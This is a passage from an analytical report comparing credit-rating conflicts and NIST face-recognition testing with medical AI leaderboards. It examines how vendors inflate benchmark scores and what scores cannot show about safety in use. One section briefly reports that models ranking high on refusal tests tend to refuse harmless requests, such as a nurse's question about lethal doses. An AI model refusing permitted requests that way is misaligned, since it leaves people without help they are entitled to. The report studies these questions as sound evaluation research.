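Levin's evidence includes an S&P analyst's email complaining that staff had to "massage" subprime figures "to preserve market share". In July 2006 S&P adopted a stricter model for new mortgage securities but chose not to retest those it had already rated. Regulatory licences were only part of the cause. Levin also blames fraud by lenders and borrowers, and a lack of data on how new kinds of mortgage would perform. Even an agency with no reason to please issuers would have struggled to rate these securities well.

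### What section 939A removed

Congress tried to take the regulatory licences back in section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law. The section ordered federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their regulations with another standard of creditworthiness. Bank regulators mostly substituted a definition that requires a bank to satisfy itself that a borrower has "adequate capacity" to pay. The bank may consult ratings but can't rely on them alone. The SEC was still removing references in June 2023, according to a statement by one of its commissioners (Lizarraga, 2023).

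Replacing the ratings created new problems. The earlier international rules sorted corporate bonds into four risk groups, but the US version that replaced them has only one. Soroushian points out that a bank therefore gets no regulatory benefit from holding safer bonds. For mortgage securities, state insurance regulators instead hired asset managers to estimate likely losses. Hanley and Nikolova (2021), in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*, found that insurers became less likely to sell distressed securities. But the new system also let insurers buy more low-rated securities while holding much less capital.

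Many legal references to credit ratings also survived. *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017) lists, among others, federal laws on financing highways and water projects, which still require investment-grade ratings. The Federal Communications Commission wrote a BBB- threshold into new rules in 2016. Section 939A also didn't bind the states or other countries. Partnoy calls this persistence "stickiness" and offers it as a warning to policymakers in other fields who are thinking of relying on private raters.

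Private use of ratings has been at least as persistent. Many investment funds refer to ratings when they limit what their managers may buy. *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income* found that 94% of US bond funds and 65% of European ones used ratings in some way by 2020, and that use had increased since the crisis. The study attributes this partly to a lack of practical alternatives, and deleting references to ratings from regulations doesn't give fund managers another way to describe risk in a contract.

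Insurance offers a recent example of a rule creating demand for generous ratings. State regulators still use ratings to set how much capital life insurers must hold. In 2021 they replaced six broad risk categories with 20 finer ones, which raised the capital charges on some insurers' bonds more than on others'. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) examines private letter ratings, which an agency discloses only to the party that pays. Life insurers' holdings of bonds with these ratings grew tenfold, to $478 billion in 2025, and the insurers whose capital charges rose most under the reform increased their use of the ratings most.

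Drexler and Polacek estimate that investment-grade bonds with private ratings defaulted about as often as publicly rated bonds three notches (steps on the rating scale) lower. They also found that investors demanded much of the extra interest on privately rated bonds because the bonds were hard to sell, so a study that counted all of that interest as hidden default risk would overstate rating inflation. Researchers at Columbia University put the gap at two to three notches. The Royal Gazette reported that the rating agency KBRA disputes the breadth of their conclusions and their use of accounting losses.

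These ratings also weaken the case for having investors pay for ratings. The insurer is both the investor and the customer, and it wants a high grade because that reduces the capital it must hold. A hospital that needed a minimum benchmark score to satisfy an auditor could prefer a lenient test for the same reason, even if it paid for the testing itself.

### How NIST tests face recognition and how buyers use the results

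The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, has tested face recognition software continuously since 2017. Developers submit software free of charge, and NIST runs it on its own computers, using photographs the developers never see. In one-to-one tests, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. In one-to-many tests, it searches for one face in a gallery that can hold millions, as police do with a picture of a suspect.

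NIST measures how often a face recognition program matches two different people and how often it misses a true match. Stricter settings reduce the first error but increase the second. To compare programs fairly, NIST holds the rate of false matches fixed and reports how many true matches each program misses. It gives separate results for visa photographs, mugshots and other kinds of image, so a program's rank can differ from one kind to another.

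NIST does not certify the face recognition software it tests. Its tests set no pass mark, and its reports carry a notice that naming a product does not imply endorsement or mean that the product is the best available. Vendors advertise their ranks anyway. The Japanese company NEC announced in October 2019 that it had come first in a NIST test. Clearview AI, which lets police search billions of photographs collected from the web, promoted its high rankings in 2021. NIST had tested Clearview's matching software but not its database, and many of the results in a real search depend on that database.

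A Virginia law in force since July 2022 bars the state's purchasing division from approving face recognition technology for police unless NIST has evaluated it. The software must also have reached at least 98% true positives on one or more relevant NIST datasets, with minimal variation by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. Vendors must supply NIST's results every year to show that they still comply.

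Virginia law makes a score on NIST's test a condition of approval, so the test is a regulatory licence there, in Partnoy's sense, rather than quasi-certification. The state had to set the 98% threshold itself because NIST sets none, and a vendor can meet it on one relevant dataset. Police might then use the software on blurred stills from a shop's security camera, where it could do much worse than on mugshots.

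### Face recognition in streets and airports

The Metropolitan Police tested NEC's face recognition software on crowds in London between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex studied six of the trials and published their findings in 2019. The software produced 42 matches that they could analyse. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. Identity checks on the other 22 confirmed only eight matches and showed that 14 were wrong.

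This result is consistent with NEC's high rank. NIST's main tests use still photographs, many of them of people facing the camera, while the police were scanning people who walked past in changing light. Crowds also contain very few wanted people, so most alerts can be wrong even if the software rarely flags someone by mistake. If 10,000 people pass a camera, five of them are wanted and the software wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the rest, it will raise about ten false alarms and at most five correct ones.

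In 2017 US Customs and Border Protection used face recognition to confirm the identities of departing passengers at nine airports. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2018 that the agency had confirmed the identities of only 85% of the passengers it processed, because of poor networks, too few staff and rushed boarding. When NIST simulated boarding with stored photographs in 2021, the seven best programs identified at least 99.5% of passengers from a single image. Some of the gap may reflect four years of better software, but the simulation also left out practical problems such as network failures at the gate.

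There is still a good case for the NIST tests. In 2014 the best software failed to find the right person in about 4% of searches of a large mugshot gallery, and by 2018 the failure rate was about 0.2%. The whole field was adopting neural networks then, so the tests explain at most part of the improvement. But they gave developers regular, independent feedback on images the developers couldn't train on, and let buyers see which vendors had fallen behind.

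The tests also exposed differences in error rates between demographic groups, which vendors had little reason to advertise. In December 2019 NIST published results for 189 programs from 99 developers. Many of the programs wrongly matched strangers 10 to 100 times more often in some groups than in others. In one-to-one tests, these errors were especially common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia. Some programs had much smaller differences, so buyers could use the results to choose a fairer one, which a single overall rank would not have let them do.

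Later evidence from Britain suggests that better software can help on the street too, if police use it carefully. The National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, tested a newer NEC program in police operations and published the results in 2023. At one of the stricter settings, the program found 89% of the people it should have found and wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. At looser settings, false alarms fell disproportionately on Black people. The police choose the setting, so two forces could buy the same highly ranked program and treat the public very differently.

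### What carries over to AI leaderboards

Most AI leaderboards, like NIST's rankings, test software apart from the rest of the system in which it is deployed. A hospital's staff, records and alert settings could affect a diagnostic tool's performance as much as cameras and thresholds affect face recognition. The British tests are a useful model for hospitals because they measured the software where people would use it.

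Credit ratings are a less certain guide to demand. The Comptroller's rulings were binding, while SAHI, India's health AI strategy, is only a recommendation. Bond funds are a closer parallel because many of them rely on ratings by choice, but they began doing so in a market that binding rules had shaped for decades. Neither example shows that a government's recommendation alone would make buyers demand a score. Virginia's law shows a more likely path, in which legislators who need a threshold adopt an existing test.

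The conflict of interest also varies among leaderboards. Rating agencies depend on fees from the companies they judge. NIST is a public body that charges developers nothing and keeps its test images secret. BODH, India's public platform for testing health AI, also uses private test sets. HealthBench is closer to the rating agencies in one respect, because OpenAI built the test and also sells models that are scored on it. Vendors can do something similar to ratings shopping when they can see several scores and choose which to publish. The remedy from Bolton and colleagues, publishing every result, would also work for a leaderboard.

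An inflated AI score could also be harder to detect than an inflated credit rating. A bond either pays or defaults, and investors learned that their AAA securities were bad when borrowers stopped paying in 2007. NIST can check face recognition results because it knows whose face is in each photograph. In medicine, the right answer is often a matter of judgement, as the disagreements among MedHELM's clinicians showed. Harm may also appear months later, in another hospital, with several possible causes. A hospital whose diagnostic tool misses one cancer in ten might not find out unless it checks the tool's results against later diagnoses.

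## What vendors gain from a high rank and how they get it

A hospital can read a leaderboard in a minute, but a trial on its own wards takes far longer. A vendor can therefore easily advertise a first-place rank, but will struggle to prove to buyers that a year of work has made its tool safer.

Official backing for a leaderboard would make a high rank more valuable to vendors, especially if tenders began to require one. Vendors already compete hard on private tests that no government has endorsed, and ministries can get some idea of what to expect from how vendors behave there.

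Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe a benchmark score, s, as s = q + ξ + ε/B, where q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias, ε is random error and B is the benchmark's validity. A less valid benchmark therefore gives noisier scores. Buyers see only s. A vendor can raise it by improving q, which is what buyers want, but it is often much cheaper to increase ξ through contamination or by optimising the system for the test.

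Esposito and Zhang also argue that private organisations invest too little in the validity of the benchmarks they make, because most of the benefit goes to others. A company that sells a product ranked on its own benchmark has a further reason not to look hard for flaws.

### Medical vendors and the tests they win

In April 2026 OpenAI published HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks written by physicians, and launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free product for doctors. About a third of the tasks are red teaming, in which physicians try to provoke mistakes with false premises and similar tricks. Corti, a Danish company that supplies AI to makers of healthcare software, responded a week later. Its *Symphony outperforms OpenAI on HealthBench* reports that the company built a prompt and configuration for its Symphony system and scored 60.5. ChatGPT for Clinicians had scored 59.0, and GPT-5.4,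 OpenAI's general model at the time, 48.1.

Corti ran the test itself and advertised a lead of at least 25% over every major model provider. That figure comes from comparing Symphony with GPT-5.4. Symphony led ChatGPT for Clinicians, the OpenAI product a hospital would more naturally compare it with, by 1.5 points. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance on a pass-or-fail test of that length.

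Corti has also published two very different scores for Symphony on the red-teaming tasks, 87.7 in its news story and 59.0 in *Ranked #1 across the benchmarks that matter*. Both are well above GPT-5.4's 30.3, and Corti cites each when calling Symphony the safest model under the most difficult conditions. A buyer who cared about safety would still want to know which score is right.

In a press release of 14 May, Corti (2026) advertised the result and announced a start-up programme that includes advice on the EU's AI Act and device rules. It said that certifying a medical device in the EU costs €200,000 to €600,000 and takes 12 to 18 months. Corti didn't claim that the score counts towards certification, but a company that can get a top score in a week has an obvious reason to do so before seeking a certificate that takes a year. VentureBeat counted three benchmark announcements from Corti in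 six weeks (*Corti's new Symphony for Speech-to-Text model beats OpenAI at medical terminology accuracy*).

Some vendors also build the test. Hangzhou Diagens Biotechnology, a Chinese medical imaging company, listed its shares in Hong Kong in March 2026 and launched a leaderboard called DoctorBench a month later. According to MedTech Spectrum's *Hangzhou Diagens Biotechnology Unveils DoctorBench Medical AI Evaluation Platform*, WiseDiag Technology's WiseDiag-v2 took first place, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Diagens sensibly designed the scoring so that a model that makes critical errors of medical fact or safety can't get a high score, however well it does elsewhere.

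Hangzhou Diagens Biotechnology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) does not list WiseDiag among the company's principal related parties, though such a list would not reveal every commercial tie. Diagens's own model, iMedImage, came first overall on DoctorBench's imaging tests and in the top three in all eight categories. Diagens also uses its findings from DoctorBench in training. That is a normal use of a test during development, but it lets the company prepare for its own benchmark in a way that its rivals can't.

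Diagens tells its shareholders that DoctorBench results are not equivalent to an evaluation of clinical effectiveness or to the validation needed to register a device. In May 2026 China's device regulator approved a different Diagens product, which helps laboratories analyse chromosomes. The approval covers two kinds of sample and requires a professional to review every chromosome before issuing a report, while first place on DoctorBench comes with no such limits. Diagens's revenue from model services doubled in the first half of 2026, but the company doesn't attribute the growth to the leaderboard, which existed for only the last two months of that period.

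In *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) introduced CSEDB, a Chinese test with 2,069 clinical questions, which 32 specialists revised, and 30 measures, 17 of them about safety. They compared six models in May and June 2025, and MedGPT beat the next best by 15.3% overall and 19.8% on safety. The first affiliation listed on the paper is Medlinker, which makes MedGPT. A PR Newswire press release, *Chinese Medical AI Team's MedGPT Tops Global Rankings in New Clinical Benchmark* (2026), mentioned both the win and the journal's well-known publisher in its headline.

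DeepSeek-R1 marked the answers and was also one of the models under test, so the team repeated the marking with three other models and got the same or nearly the same order. When translators put 210 of the questions into English, MedGPT still led by about 10%. But on HealthBench Consensus, a version of OpenAI's original test, MedGPT led DeepSeek-R1 by only 0.902 to 0.893. HealthBench Consensus may be easier, which would leave the best models little room to differ. The lead would also be smaller there if MedGPT's developers and CSEDB's designers shared a particular view of what a good answer contains.

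| Test | Who built it | Who came first | Tie between builder and winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | OpenAI | ChatGPT for Clinicians at launch, then Corti's Symphony in Corti's own run | OpenAI owns the first winner; Corti competes with OpenAI |
| DoctorBench, language models | Diagens | WiseDiag-v2 | None among Diagens's listed principal related parties |
| DoctorBench, imaging | Diagens | iMedImage | Diagens owns the winner |
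| CSEDB | Medlinker and hospital specialists | MedGPT | Medlinker makes the winner |

GPT-4.1 graded the answers on OpenAI's original HealthBench and was also one of the models tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 was one of the two OpenAI models that outscored doctors.

None of this proves that anybody rigged a test. A company that knows a field well may build both a good test and a good product, and OpenAI made its test open enough for a competitor to beat it within a week. Buyers should still give more weight to a product's results on tests that its vendor didn't build.

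### The best of 27 variants

The best-documented account of how vendors pursue a high rank concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for general-purpose chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators estimate each model's strength from which models it beat, much as chess federations rate players. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) draws on two million of these contests and covers 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

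Singh and colleagues found that the operators let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on a leaderboard for images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard between January and March. Academic laboratories had none, and the researchers infer that only some providers knew they could test privately.

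Many members of the team work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, so they have a stake in the complaint. But they also ran an experiment in which they entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is unremarkable. On the Arena's scale, a 17-point lead means an expected win in about 52% of contests, yet four other models ranked between the two copies. When the team entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them.

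The size of the advantage from testing many versions is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Testing several versions does give an advantage, because the highest of several noisy scores is, on average, higher than a single one.

The same effect is easy to calculate for an ordinary benchmark. Suppose a medical test has 500 questions, and a model would answer 85% correctly if it were given an endless supply of similar ones. Its score on any particular 500 depends partly on luck. The standard error, which is the typical gap between that score and 85%, is √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 500), or about 1.6 percentage points.

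Now suppose the vendor makes 27 variants, each with a true accuracy of 85% and independent errors. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.0 standard errors above the mean. The top-scoring variant will therefore score about 3.2 points too high, and the vendor can publish a score of about 88.2% without improving the model.

In practice, the variants would all answer the same 500 questions. If those questions happen to be easy, all 27 variants score too high together. By picking the highest scorer, the vendor therefore gains only from the part of the error that differs between variants. If the correlation between the variants' errors is r, the expected gain is 3.2 points multiplied by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.75, an illustrative figure for closely related variants, halves the gain to 1.6 points, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to about 1.0.

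Even 1.6 points could move a model past several rivals on the finance and legal tests that Stanford HAI described, where scores are close together. A buyer reading the leaderboard would not know how many variants each vendor had tried. Trying many variants resembles ratings shopping, except that the vendor tries several models rather than several raters.

### Training for the format, the questions and the marker

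A vendor can also train a model for a particular test. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on the same budget but with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena, then compared them on ArenaHard, a test built from prompts like those Arena visitors write. The version with no Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, and the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The extra data had limited benefits on other tasks, so most of the improvement was specific to the Arena's style of question and answer.

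Some companies had much more of this practice material than others. The team estimates that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Testing more private variants also brings in more data. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

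Contamination can be accidental because companies train models on huge amounts of web text, which ends up including published tests. Even a small leak matters. Suppose 50 of the 500 medical questions have leaked, and the model answers all 50 correctly from memory and gets its usual 85% on the other 450. Its score rises to 86.5%. That extra 1.5 points is nearly as much as the vendor gained from 27 closely related variants.

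Esposito and Zhang expect easy questions to leak more often than hard ones, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and circulate them less widely. A leak of easy questions would help weak models most, since strong models would have answered them correctly anyway, and the gaps between models would look smaller than they are. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a question separates the best systems only while its difficulty is close to the limit of their ability. As systems improve, fewer old questions remain useful, and writing replacements requires scarcer and more expensive experts. This is a theoretical argument from May 2026, not a measurement of contamination in any medical leaderboard.

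When models answer in free text, vendors can train them to write in ways the marker scores highly. A longer reply has more chances to meet the criteria in a rubric, so a vendor might train its model to pad its answers. OpenAI tries to prevent this on HealthBench Professional by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. Other features that raise scores, such as a particular order of headings, are harder to penalise.

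Wang and colleagues tested how much a prompt alone can raise a model's scores. They wrote structured instructions to guide DeepSeek-R1 towards safe and useful advice, and refined them on 120 CSEDB cases. Before trying the instructions on 60 other cases, they recorded a digital fingerprint of the text so that any later change could be detected. The safety score rose on the new cases too. The effectiveness score also rose, but by too little to rule out chance.

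That is partly good news, because a hospital could use the same instructions. But the team scored both sets of cases the same way, so the experiment can't show whether the instructions made the advice safer or only changed its layout to suit the marker. The result also makes MedGPT's win harder to interpret, because the general-purpose models had no special medical instructions in the main test, and better prompts might have closed some of the gap.

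A vendor can retake a public test as often as it likes. Wizwand's unofficial table, *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional*, lists three versions of the MDIA system, all dated May 2026, with scores of 57.75, 61.66 and 62.72. The version numbers run from 1.0.41 to 1.0.53, so the developers may have made others that aren't listed. The gains could be real improvements in medical reasoning, but a vendor that checks each new version against the same 525 tasks is practicing on the test, so its final score will be at least a little too high.

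### Llama 4 and the version on the leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1,417, which put it in second place. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, but not prominently. The Arena's operators said Meta should have been clearer, and they tightened their own policy. When they tested the released version, it ranked 32nd.

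Singh and colleagues point out that the Arena did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard matched the one a company offered to customers. Even an accurate score is of little use to a buyer if the two versions differ. Voters may have preferred the experimental version of Maverick, for example, but it was not available to customers.

A hospital could get a model that differs from the one tested even if the vendor has no secret version. The vendor might update the model after the test, give it less computing time per answer to save money, or run it with a different prompt. Symphony scored 60.5 with one prompt and configuration, so a start-up that builds its own product on Symphony can't assume the product would score the same. A vendor that advertises the rank of one version while selling another may also face a false advertising claim.

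### Distortion without bad faith

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. Only the adversarial variant requires someone to exploit the measure for their own ends.

The regressional form of Goodhart's law applies whenever a vendor picks its top scorer, because a high score reflects both quality and luck. Suppose the 27 model variants really do differ, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points in true accuracy, and luck adds independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. The observed scores will then have a standard deviation of √(1.2² + 1.6²), or 2.0 points, and the top score will be about 4.0 points above the average. On average, only 1.4 of those points will reflect higher true accuracy. An honest vendor is right to choose the top scorer, which is probably one of its better models, but will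 still overestimate how good it is.

Extremal distortion occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails under heavy optimization. Among typical replies to a worried patient, those that mention more warning signs may well be safer. But a model trained to earn every available point could list twenty warning signs, and the patient may overlook the one that calls for an ambulance.

In the causal variant, a vendor improves something that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. For example, models that know more medicine may also organise their answers better. If a vendor trains a weak model to organise its answers, a marker who rewards organisation will score it higher, although it knows no more medicine than before.

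Meta's use of an unreleased version fits the adversarial variant, since the rank earned by one model was used to publicize another. Its 27 private tests are harder to classify, because developers usually finish with several candidates and need some way to choose, and the Arena's operators allowed private testing. Outsiders can't infer a company's intentions from a score, so its conduct is better evidence. A vendor that discloses how many versions it tried and leaves the low scores public is probably not trying to mislead anybody.

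The difference between honest error and gaming matters for assigning blame, but much less to a hospital choosing a tool. A score that is three points too high misleads the purchasing committee equally whether the vendor was lucky or dishonest. A ministry that wants reliable scores therefore needs more than rules against cheating.

### When training for a test produces real skill

Vendors can reasonably reply to much of this criticism that a good test is worth training for. Medical students learn medicine by practising on past papers. Many of HealthBench Professional's tasks involve physicians presenting false premises, and a model that learns to question such premises gains a skill useful on a ward, even if its developers only wanted a high rank.

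Some evidence links high scores to clinical skill. Kim and Yoon (2025) compared models' scores on medical question-answering benchmarks with 702 evaluations of 85 models on clinical work, taken from 168 studies. The rank correlation was 0.59, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Benchmark scores correlated considerably more strongly with one another than with clinical performance, so the benchmarks also have something in common besides clinical skill, perhaps their question format. A correlation across many models also can't show whether one vendor's latest five-point gain came from improved clinical skill.

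A tester can find that out by changing one feature of the test at a time and checking whether the gain survives. Fresh questions of the same kind remove the effects of luck and leaked answers, which is also why some operators keep their test sets hidden. In the earlier example, the best of 27 equal variants would fall from 88.2% to about 85% on a new set. One retest won't settle a small difference, because the same model's scores on two independent sets of 500 questions typically differ by about 2.3 points. A drop of three points could therefore be chance, but a drop of ten almost certainly isn't.

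New questions in the same format won't reveal whether a model has learned only that format. Testers need a different test of the same skill, preferably from people with no stake in the product. The gain in the Arena experiment mostly failed this check, and MedGPT's lead only narrowly passed it.

Checking whether a vendor has tuned its model to the AI marker requires another comparison, in which doctors judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. On 411 oncology criteria from CSEDB, DeepSeek-R1's marking agreed with doctors almost as well as the doctors agreed with one another (0.42 against 0.45). That is reassuring about the marking in general, but overall agreement can hide errors that favour one product. A fairer check would test whether MedGPT's lead over each rival stays the same when doctors do all the marking.

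The tester also has to obtain the product through the ordinary sales channel, with its usual settings. Otherwise the vendor can supply a special version for the retest too. When the Arena's operators tested the public download of Maverick, it ranked 32nd.

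## What a score can and cannot show about safety in use

Even when a vendor is honest and its score holds up on every retest, the score shows only how well the model does on the test. To conclude that the product is safe in use, a buyer has to make four further inferences, any of which can be wrong: that the questions measure the skill, that the skill carries over to the real task, that the deployed system performs as well as the model tested, and that next month's version will perform as well as today's.

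### From the questions to next month's version

A model can give the right answers without having the skill named in a benchmark's title. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether tests of the same thing ranked the models in a similar order. One benchmark was BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model. A typical question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. The models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests, so a bank that used BBQ to choose a fair lending assistant might select for reasoning ability rather than fairness.

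The scoring method also matters. Desai and colleagues found that, among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Rankings were especially similar across tests marked by an AI model. HealthBench and parts of MedHELM are marked this way, so a model may do well on both partly because it writes in a style that AI markers score highly.

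Two safety tests can disagree without either being bad, because "safety" covers several things. Models that rank high for refusing harmful requests tend to rank low for answering harmless ones. A nurse who asks what dose of a drug is lethal needs an answer, and the model that scores highest on a refusal test may not give one.

A sector benchmark may also add little to what a buyer can learn from a general ranking. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on all of 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or work with software tools. A single general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the tests shared, and those four did not form a factor of their own, although several factors together predicted scores on them slightly better than one general factor did. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that 35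 of 49 benchmarks were predictable from a model's other scores, with a typical error below 15%. First place in "finance" may therefore mostly mean that a model is strong at everything.

Skill on a test doesn't show that a model can do a real task when the work differs from the test. A tool that checks insurance claims might read clean forms perfectly but fail on blurred scans with a page missing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the simpler example that a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses convenient numbers, so a model's result on it doesn't predict how well the model will handle awkward ones.

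The mix of cases in tests also differs from the mix in real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) combined test results for Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, with data on what people ask chatbots. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. Sexual requests were also more common in real use, at about 6 in 100 queries, compared with about 5 in 10,000 for self-harm. On these figures, the model would fail on self-harm about once in 90,000 queries and on sexual content about once in 110, or roughly 800 times as often. The self-harm failures could still be the more serious problem, since one of them might lead to a death.

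The rest of the deployed system can matter more than the choice of model. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui et al., 2026) describes a test of AI agents on ten industrial maintenance scenarios. Llama 4 Maverick scored between 50% and 68% when it searched the reference documents once, and about 90% when it could search in several steps. The multi-step version took around two minutes per answer, compared with 20 seconds or less for the single search. A much smaller model with multi-step search scored 60%, about as well as Maverick with a single search. Ten scenarios are very few, but the gap between the two search methods is much larger than the differences between leading models on most leaderboards. A hospital that needs an answer within seconds might have to use the weaker version of a highly ranked model.

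Finally, a score can go out of date even if the vendor changes nothing. An insurer adds new treatments, hospitals redesign their forms, and staff who once checked every answer start to trust the tool. If the vendor updates the model, a buyer needs to know which version was tested. Yu and colleagues recommend that testers record the date, the settings and a digital fingerprint of the model. Retesting would help, but a model can answer the same question differently from run to run. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), one run of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with the majority result of 20 runs on only 92.5% of prompts.

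### Whether first place is good enough

India's public hospital insurance scheme handles nearly 40,000 claims a day, Rediff reports. An AI system that decided these claims with 98% accuracy would make about 800 errors a day, and one with 97% accuracy would make about 1,200. A ranking would show that the first system makes fewer errors, but not whether 800 a day is tolerable. Both systems may be good enough if the scheme's staff can find and correct 1,500 wrong decisions a day, but neither is good enough if they can correct only 500.

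The kind of error matters as much as the number. Suppose the first system's 800 errors are 400 wrongful refusals, which could delay an operation, and 400 overpayments. The second system makes 100 wrongful refusals and 1,100 overpayments. The second system costs the scheme more money but harms patients less. It would still rank second on a leaderboard that counts every error equally.

An average score can also hide a failure that affects only the patients who need one particular treatment. The scheme covers more than 1,900 treatment packages, so each accounts for about 21 claims a day on average. A system that wrongly refused every claim for one such package would lose only about 0.05 percentage points of accuracy, which might not change its rank.

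To judge whether a system is adequate, someone accountable for the results has to set a limit for each kind of harmful error and measure the system against it. How the system compares with current practice also matters. If clerks now make 2,000 similarly serious errors a day, even the second-ranked system would be an improvement, and waiting for a perfect one would harm patients.

Ranking models requires different questions from checking whether a model is safe enough to use. A leaderboard operator who wants to separate the best models will drop the questions they all answer correctly and pay experts to write harder ones. But most cases in practice are routine, and a safety check should keep routine questions in case the next version of a model starts to get them wrong.

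Esposito and Zhang estimate the extra cost of hard questions using pay data from micro1, a company that supplies expert workers for AI training and evaluation. The hourly premium workers earned over their main jobs was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. They propose publicly funded tests that keep the live questions secret but disclose everything else, including who runs the test, how the organizers choose experts and check for contamination, and when they retire old questions. That would keep a ranking informative for longer, but someone would still have to decide how many errors are acceptable.

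### How rare harms escape a test

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advised surgeons that if none of n patients has had a complication, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n.

The rule assumes that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that value is roughly 3/n.

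A model that gives 5,000 clean answers, one for each conversation in a test the size of HealthBench, could therefore still fail 6 times in 10,000, or 24 times a day at 40,000 claims a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and even that rate would allow four failures a day. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) considers unsafe outputs that occur about once in a million attempts. At that rate, a system with 40,000 uses a day would produce an unsafe output about every 25 days, and ruling out a rate that high would take three million clean trials.

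Benchmarks are much better at detecting common failures than rare ones. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that 299 trials without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. But a model that fails 1 time in 10,000 has about a 61% chance of completing 5,000 trials without a mistake. A public test therefore needs few trials to reject a tool that often gives dangerous advice, but it is a poor way to establish that a catastrophic error almost never happens.

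The 3/n rule also gives too low an upper bound when questions resemble one another. Suppose the 5,000 questions are 500 groups, each containing ten versions of the same question, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 2,600 independent trials. The upper bound rises from 6 to about 11 failures in 10,000. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide, but more exact methods also raise the bound.

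More importantly, the bound covers only situations like those in the test. Kaur compared the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. These prompts imitate attacks, so they should differ from ordinary queries. But a clean result on them does not bound the harm to ordinary users unless the tester can show why the result should be related to that harm.

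Testers can run fewer trials if they use tests that are more likely to expose failures. Kaur imagines an expert attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack would then be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers on an ordinary benchmark, for a harm that occurs at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The percentages are illustrative, and a tester would have to measure them before relying on the result.

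Another approach is to make a rare failure more common in a modified model, study it there and estimate how often it happens in the original. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) got within a factor of three of the measured rate for 30 of 35 failures in one run. The failures were specific coding habits, such as comparing security tokens incorrectly. The method needs a failure that someone can define and count, so it would help less with a harm that nobody has thought of.

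### What reviews of benchmarks have found

Three reviews have checked how well published benchmarks support their claims. Bean and colleagues read 445 papers on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, and Yu and colleagues examined 210 safety benchmarks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) scored 56 medical benchmarks against 46 criteria.

| Review | Benchmarks | What the reviewers counted |
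|---|---|---|
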